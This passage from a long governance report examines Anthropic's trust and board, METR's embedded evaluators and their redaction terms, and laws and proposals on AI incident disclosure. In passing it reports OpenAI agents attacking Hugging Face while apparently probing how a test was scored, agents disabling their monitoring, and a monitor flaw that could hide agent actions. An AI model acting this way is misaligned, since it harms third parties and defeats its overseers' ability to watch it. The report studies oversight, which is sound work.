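The public does not know what the trustees advised. The earlier policy required the board to consult them, so they should have had a chance to object, but the Trust was weak at the time. Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar appear to have been the only trustees, and none specialized in AI safety. The Trust had also elected at most three directors, because Narasimhan had not yet joined the board.

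The trustees may have accepted Anthropic's reasoning, or opposed the change and lost. If they had published their view, customers and employees would have known whether the Trust thought the new policy served the company's mission. A statement of support would have helped Anthropic answer its critics, and an objection would have put pressure on the board to explain itself.

### The stock-market listing

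Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It is unclear whether the trustees supported the listing or asked for conditions. The Trust kept its right to elect four directors, but the founders gained a stronger position alongside it.

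The seven founders now jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Other employees have a class of shares that lets them vote on a few specific matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

If he is right, the managers whom the Trust is supposed to supervise can override it. Fried and Reiter defended the stockholders' power to end the Trust as a check on trustees who go too far, but they had in mind investors using that power. An override that depends on the company's own leaders is harder to defend, because trustees who wanted to expose a mistake by management would have to worry about how those leaders might respond.

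The founders' special share can lapse. If the entity that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. The founders' and employees' special shares then disappear, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. This would give the Trust more power, but it could be many years away.

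Because a single holder, the Trust, can elect most of the directors, Anthropic is also exempt from some of Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors and oversee governance. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Both hold seats that the Trust fills, so the trustees could hear about safety problems through the committee.

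Anthropic's contracts put commercial pressure on the Trust's directors, even though public investors cannot vote them out. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion a quarter. Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If the directors delay a major model, Anthropic may earn less while still having to meet its purchase and lease commitments.

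Anthropic has room to accept some delay. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit. That warning would make it harder for stockholders to claim that a costly safety decision had surprised them.

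On Anthropic's first day of trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Read literally, his promise goes further than the February policy because it makes no exception for a close competitor. The directors elected by the Trust are in the best position to hold him to it. Customers would find it hard to tell if the directors failed to do so, because they cannot see what the board knew when it allowed a release.

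### Is choosing directors enough?

Anthropic argues that the Trust works best through the board. It wrote in 2023 that it expected the directors to make the important decisions and did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. The Trust would focus on extreme events. For example, it could make sure that Anthropic's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than make being first to market their top priority.

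There is a good case for acting through directors. A director can question managers, examine confidential plans and vote to change them before any harm occurs, while an outside panel with a right to publish may learn of a plan too late to stop it. Directors who owe their seats to the Trust also have less reason to fear investors. Executives may drop a plan because they expect the board to reject it, so the lack of a public dispute is weak evidence that the Trust has failed.

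It is equally weak evidence that the Trust has worked, because Anthropic would look much the same from outside if the trustees approved whatever management proposed. The vacant seats matter more, because private influence cannot explain why the Trust did not use its majority for months. The Trust may have had trouble finding a candidate without conflicts of interest. loops presumed that Kreps left because of such a conflict.

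A majority on the board may not be enough either, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 without explaining why. Anthropic's employees also own shares that could lose value in a fight over the company's leadership. Directors who wanted to stop a profitable release would be more likely to keep the staff's support if the Trust had already published evidence of the danger.

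The Trust could have a right to publish and still choose directors. It could issue a short yearly report on whether Anthropic had consulted it about policy changes, whether the trustees had objected, and why any board seat was empty. The report would reveal little of value to competitors. The trustees could begin by explaining their view of the February policy, unless a duty of confidentiality prevents them.

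## Outside evaluators with a right to publish, from METR at Anthropic to OpenAI's plans

Anthropic's trustees have no stated right to publish what they learn about the company, but six outside evaluators have had that right since October 2026. They are from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, and they are "embedded" in Anthropic, meaning they have continuing access close to an employee's. They cannot halt a release or make Anthropic itself publish anything, and Anthropic can remove some kinds of information from their reports. That autumn, AI developers and evaluators disagreed mainly about how much a company may remove.

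### The argument over editorial control

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported. OpenAI wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing, and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Evaluators would control their findings, but companies could protect sensitive information.

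That exception left room for dispute. According to two people familiar with the talks, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

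Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

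Much of the Reuters account is consistent with these answers. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and a company may control the most important passages of a text without controlling all of it. But Reuters' sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their description against the draft contracts.

By 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had apparently softened. Reuters had not yet published its story, so the story cannot have caused the change. An open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, may have helped. It set out evaluators' demands for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Amodei had also made his promise only a few weeks earlier, and Anthropic may have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of breaking it shortly before a share offering.

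METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Private interviews matter because few employees will criticise a planned launch in front of their manager. That month, OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact at the company, which probably made such conversations feel riskier.

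### The terms at Anthropic

The next day Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the information instead and share evidence and conclusions with the public.

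METR's six staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026), Anthropic employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

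Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. A public complaint would hurt Anthropic's reputation, which gives the company a reason to redact sparingly, although readers could not judge for themselves who was right.

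The excluded categories could also hide problems. If Anthropic investigated an incident through its lawyers, METR might not see the findings. A change in a model's architecture could make its reasoning harder to monitor, and evaluators who cannot examine the architecture might notice the effect late or miss the cause.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, which Reuters described:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluators |
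|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can challenge this publicly | None announced |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. In September it called Faculty its first embedded evaluator, but the two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic has also held early talks with Hugging Face.

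Anthropic can reasonably start newcomers on limited terms, since an evaluator that misunderstands a model could publish a damaging error. But a first-tier evaluator needs Anthropic's approval for its report and may also be hoping for a promotion. Both give it reason to avoid offending the company when readers know least about the quality of its work.

### METR's report on the Hugging Face attack

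METR had already published a major investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, in August 2026. It covered the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI gave the investigators access but did not pay METR for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. In the end they had the messages and files from the agents' main message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' unedited written reasoning.

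The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week. It excluded earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and repairs. METR and Redwood could therefore describe what the agents did and thought during the attack, but not whether it was part of a longer pattern or how well OpenAI had responded. Answers to those two questions would be better evidence of whether managers had put speed ahead of safety.

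OpenAI published its own account, which METR did not see beforehand, so the public got both the company's reading of the agents' reasoning and an outside one. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Readers would have had more reason to doubt this conclusion if it had come only from OpenAI.

OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. METR wrote that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

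Reuters reported that the evaluators also admitted that, when they drafted, edited and redacted the report, they considered the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. This restraint may be sensible, since a harsher report might have meant no investigation of the next attack. But it also means that a company can influence a report without redacting anything, because evaluators want the company and its rivals to let them in again.

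### OpenAI's terms

While that investigation was under way, METR and Redwood were also testing embedded evaluation at OpenAI on a small scale. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each organisation looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

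The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report. A broad public summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it.

METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, or even that it had redacted anything. This differs from the standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters in the same month, which lets evaluators say whether major redactions were made. There was good reason to keep the technical details private until OpenAI had fixed the flaws, but much less reason to hide that something had been redacted, because knowing that would not help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

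OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it actually used, but they had not verified this. The pilot seems to have improved OpenAI's security, and the company acted on findings that were mostly private. But fixing a monitoring system costs far less than delaying a model, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to an expensive recommendation.

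If the embedded assessments OpenAI announced in November let evaluators disclose redactions, that would be the simplest sign that the assessments have moved beyond the pilot's terms. Under the pilot's rule, readers could not tell a complete summary from a censored one, so OpenAI's September promise of editorial independence was hard to check.

### What Anthropic removed in November

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Since October 2025, scores on the company's main index of benchmarks had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw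 no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

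thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. That loss matters because a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power, might keep the acceleration from continuing. Outsiders who doubt that the path is clear have to take METR's word for it. METR itself acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an independent check would have been especially useful.

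Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drove the acceleration would be commercially damaging. He also said that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and that this would increase the dangers METR was worried about.

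This is a better argument for secrecy than trade secrets alone, because it would apply even if Anthropic did not care about money. If one technique explained much of the gain, rivals would have good reason to copy it. But the safety and commercial reasons cover the same information, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have redacted less if publication had threatened only its profits.

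Anthropic made the November redactions under a contract that let it remove any non-public information, whereas the terms it announced in October allow redactions only in narrow categories. McCandlish also described the study as separate from the embedded programme, so the redactions are not evidence of how the October terms work in practice. If Anthropic removed as much from a report by the embedded team, METR would have the right to say whether it thought the redactions were justified.

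METR's recent work has in fact come out under several sets of terms:

| Work | What evaluators could see | Company's control over the text | Disclosure of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Messages and transcripts, mostly from one week | OpenAI could redact non-public information | METR said whether they affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI monitoring pilot, October | Internal code, documents and some staff | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact | Evaluators could not disclose them independently |
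| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | METR said there were none |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR could disclose them and say whether findings depended on them |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Most of what a risk assessor there sees | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | METR can dispute them publicly |

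The misalignment review in the table shows that a company may not use all the control it has. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. Anthropic also tolerated sharper criticism in May, when METR (2026) judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. But if a company vetoes a review, the public may never learn that it existed, so the published reviews probably make evaluators look freer than they are.

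### A gap between the public and private reports

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accompanied the November study and is the best example so far of what an evaluator with inside access can reveal. METR had read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up from AI as large but still less than double.

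*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of its report than in the public one. The company's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

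The public wording was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97, and METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. The omission still mattered, because METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote about the study as her colleagues' work, thought from reading it that Anthropic had by then crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

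To reveal this gap, METR needed the right to get information and the right to publish what it found. Even with redactions, it could publish a doubt that the company had left out of its own account.

The disclosure may not have hurt Anthropic much. It came two weeks before the company's shares began trading, and investors could have read the news of faster progress as a reason to buy. It was more awkward for Amodei, who had recently called on the industry to slow down. A finding that delayed a product or showed customers that it was unsafe would be a harder test of the arrangement.

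McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with new safety and security measures. He did not attribute these plans to METR's findings. No evaluator's finding since October is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard better than most firms could. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, according to its *Updates*, so losing access to one company would not bankrupt it.

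METR's operations depend partly on AI companies, which have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for use. Without their cooperation, it could still test public models, but it could not study unreleased ones or read internal records. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If one of them expected a bad result from a later exercise, it could decline to take part.

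Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A commercial evaluator could have fees at stake as well as access. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. If Anthropic becomes a paying client, Faculty could help people trust its reports by publishing how much of its revenue comes from Anthropic.

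The number of evaluators also limits what they can find. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can order changes, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them.

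The companies have some reason to worry about people moving between them. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher who knew both companies' methods could reveal something useful without meaning to. Separate teams would reduce this risk, but they would also make it harder to notice the same dangerous behaviour at both companies. Evaluators might also go easy on a company they hoped to work for later. A waiting period before they could take a job there would address this without restricting what they can study.

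Outside access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information. The incidents support the companies' case for controlling the devices and storage evaluators use, but do little to justify controlling what conclusions they publish, since an attacker gains nothing from learning that METR thinks a model is risky.

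### An evaluator beside a board committee

METR can tell the public about a danger in an Anthropic model but cannot stop the company from releasing it, so its influence depends on how customers, employees, investors or regulators react. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), by contrast, can halt a model's release but has no published right to tell anyone why.

Timing weakens that influence. METR's review of Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July came out on 5 November, about 16 weeks later. If the models had posed a serious danger, the public would have learned of it from METR long after Anthropic had made its main decisions about them. A committee with a veto can act while a model is still being tested, if somebody brings it the evidence.

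The evaluators could supply that evidence. The full 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring, for example, would give the SSC's part-time directors a technical account that managers had not written. Anthropic's trustees and the two directors on its safety committee could use METR's unredacted findings in the same way. For this to work reliably, evaluators would need the right to send their full reports directly to the committee before managers decide what to redact for the public.

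## Laws and proposals that would require disclosure or a safety committee

METR can publish what it learns at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to let it. A law does not depend on a company's consent, and since 2025 several US states have required AI developers to report on safety. Some of these reports are public, but in California, reports of actual incidents go to officials in confidence.

### California's SB 53

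California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train frontier models, which it defines as models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Report | Who must make it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | Reviewed every year | The public |
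| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add the results of their risk assessments | Before release | The public |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Officials only |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another schedule the company sets | Officials only |

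The framework must describe the company's internal governance, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. Large developers must also describe any role outsiders played in their risk assessments, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A company could probably meet both requirements without revealing that its safety committee had objected to a release.

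The two confidential reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a model in internal use, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. Officials may share the report with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but nobody can obtain it through a public records request, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary of incidents that does not identify the companies.

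SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Only four kinds of event count:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

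Most near misses fall outside the definition. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, so it would probably count only if it fell into the last category. The OpenAI agents that disabled their monitoring fit that category better, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether they had materially raised the risk.

Because reports under SB 53 are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had already reported any of the 80-odd incidents that later came out in the Attorney General's lawsuit. The reporting deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time.

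Companies may redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the originals for five years. Readers therefore learn more about redactions than they did from METR's pilot at OpenAI.

Only the Attorney General can seek fines, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Companies may worry more about the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, described in ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. If a court found that a developer had misled the public about safety, the developer could lose far more money from customers leaving than it would pay in fines.

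The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or their superiors about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with directors at least once a quarter.

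This gives directors information that managers did not write, but only if employees recognise a danger. SB 53 does not protect conversations with journalists or with outside evaluators such as METR, although other laws may protect some of them.

### New York, Illinois and the audit laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

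Illinois's SB 315 requires independent safety audits from 2028. California has passed two related laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, and its new legislation creates a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also cover internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation.

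An audit can find problems that a company missed or chose not to classify as incidents. Validation should keep incompetent auditors out of the market, but it may not stop a company from choosing the most lenient of the competent ones. If only the company and officials see the results, customers cannot act on them.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. The framework for these reviews was confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the White House to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

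On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord is one page long, and Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company commits to four layers of control:

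1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

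The committee therefore has a limited right to information. The text does not give the committee or the auditor a right to publish, and it does not mention a power to stop a release. According to the text, the four layers will give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", but it has no provision for showing the public any of the evidence.

The accord sets no consequences for breaches, according to MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety". Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the agreement also names no common auditor or testing method, so a good result may mean different things at different companies.

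When OpenAI signed the accord, its board already had a safety committee that could veto releases, a power that goes further than the accord. The accord could make a bigger difference at a company without such a committee.

On 3 December officials met the signatories, and the White House announced deadlines. SpaceX represented xAI, which it owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker promise about an independent board committee, which they will "aim to" have meet by the January date to review compliance.

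The White House's announcement, as CNA reported it, did not mention publishing what the auditors or committees find. A company that hires its own auditor can also choose not to rehire it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. A shared disclosure rule would put honest companies at less of a disadvantage, because customers would see every developer's problems, not just the most open one's. But Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

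### A safety committee required by corporate law

A company can dissolve a voluntary committee, as Google did in 2019. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that US states amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. They see OpenAI's loss of safety staff in 2024 as a sign that its combination of a nonprofit and a for-profit company had not worked.

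Their committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety from universities, AI labs or other private companies. The US venture capital industry's trade association might publish a list of willing candidates. The committee would keep up with AI's risks and benefits, with help from experts inside and outside the company. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a structure for holding managers to it.

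Requiring both independence and expertise would answer common criticisms of the bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic. But experts from AI labs may have worked for a competitor or hope to work for one. It also seems odd for an association of investors to keep the list of people meant to restrain companies that investors own.

Fan and Nguyen's proposal gives the safety committee no right to veto a release or to publish. They model the committee on a listed company's audit committee, which oversees the accounts and handles employees' complaints about accounting. An audit committee's work leads to public financial statements, but Fan and Nguyen do not propose an equivalent public report on safety. The full board could reject the safety committee's advice without telling anyone.

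They also describe the reform as making safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". This would be a step backwards for OpenAI if it replaced the mission-only rule for safety decisions. Because each state writes its own corporate law, a company could move its registration to a state without the requirement, unless many states adopted it.

### Disclosure through securities law

US securities law already makes listed companies publish information that could hurt their share price. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it for AI. The proposal is based on the cybersecurity rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, which requires a company to report a serious cyber incident on Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, and to describe in its annual report how it manages cyber risk.

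They make five recommendations:

- The SEC should explain which AI incidents its existing rules cover, such as major model failures, outages and important changes to safety guardrails.
- Form 8-K should have its own item for AI incidents.
- Annual reports should have a section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how it tests its systems and which suppliers it depends on.
- The SEC should prosecute misleading claims about AI.
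- Congress and the SEC should make it harder for large companies to avoid these duties by staying private.

The last recommendation responds to the 2012 JOBS Act, which raised the threshold for mandatory public reporting from 500 shareholders to 2,000. Employees paid in shares do not count towards the total, and an investment vehicle counts as one shareholder however many people invest through it. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind each vehicle. They would also make a company report once it had raised, for example, $1 billion privately or reached 250 shareholders.

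One paper argues that companies say little about AI risks, based on 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. About two-thirds of the filings that could be classified were positive, and safety rarely came up. Investors would therefore learn little about AI safety from these filings. The two-thirds figure does not show that companies hid bad news, because an AI model classified the filings and many of them announced ordinary business deals.

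Anthropic has had to follow the SEC's rules for listed companies since its shares began trading in November 2026. OpenAI would have to do so if it listed. The present rules would reveal some of the events that matter most to a safety committee, but not others:

| Event | What a listed company must publish |
|---|---|
| A material cyber attack on its own systems | A description within four business days of deciding that the attack is material |
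| A director's resignation over a disagreement about how the company operates | The circumstances within four business days, along with any letter the director wrote about them |
| The dismissal of its chief executive | The fact and the date within four business days, but not the reasons |
| A safety committee's decision to delay a model | No specific rule, though a delay likely to have a large effect on results should appear in the next quarterly or annual report |
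| An attack by its AI agents on another organisation | No specific rule, though it may have to report serious legal or financial consequences |

The rule on resignations lets directors make a dispute public without the company's consent. At Anthropic it covers Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee, but it does not cover the trustees. Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board six months before the listing, so the company did not have to explain his departure under the rule. If OpenAI's for-profit company listed, the rule would not cover Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two members of its safety committee who are supposed to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

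Securities law mainly protects investors, so harm to other people counts only so far as it might hurt the company financially. An event is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would cost. If an incident has a one-in-ten chance of costing a company $10 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion, which is 5% of the value of a company worth $20 billion but only 0.05% of the value of one worth $2 trillion. The largest developers could therefore treat many dangerous incidents as immaterial, although courts consider more than the size of a loss.

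The four-day deadline also starts when the company decides that an incident is material, so managers have some control over the date. They must decide without unreasonable delay, but SB 53's deadline is harder to postpone because it starts when the company discovers the incident.

### Can regulators do without an internal committee?

Public officials have powers that an internal committee lacks, such as the power to issue subpoenas, which California's Attorney General used on OpenAI. Officials also do not depend on the company for their jobs. Where a legal duty is clear and a regulator enforces it, a company may not need a committee to make it disclose a problem.

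But a regulator has to know what to ask for. California announced its investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack became public. Before the attack, the people best placed to raise the alarm were OpenAI's own staff, who underestimated the warning signs. Regulators depend on somebody inside the company, who is more likely to be an engineer than a director.

A committee is more useful once a concern reaches it, because it can decide whether a borderline case counts as an incident, question managers who want to leave it out and, if it has a veto, hold back the model in the meantime. Neither SB 53 nor the White House accord gives the committee a role in reporting incidents to the state. Legislators could require it to certify that it has seen the full list of incidents and agrees with the company's decisions about which to report. US law already requires chief executives and finance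 chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports.

Directors who had to sign such a certificate would have a strong reason to demand the list and hire staff who could check it. They might also report trivial cases to protect themselves, and some qualified people would refuse to serve if they could be personally liable for a mistake.

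## Evidence from other companies on whether disclosure and board committees change conduct

The laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 are based on the assumption that a company behaves better when it has to publish its problems or report them to a committee. AI developers are not yet a good test of this, because there are few of them and they have often changed their products, policies and overseers at the same time. The evidence from older industries is better, and the strongest study is of disclosure by American mining companies.

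### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial reform. The section required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector issued an imminent danger order, the company also had to announce it on Form 8-K within four business days.

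Almost everything disclosed under the rule was already public. The federal mine safety regulator had posted inspection, violation and injury records on its website since 2000. But a mine's listed owner was often a subsidiary, so investors would have had to work out which records belonged to which parent company. The rule therefore mostly changed who was likely to see the information, which makes it a useful natural experiment.

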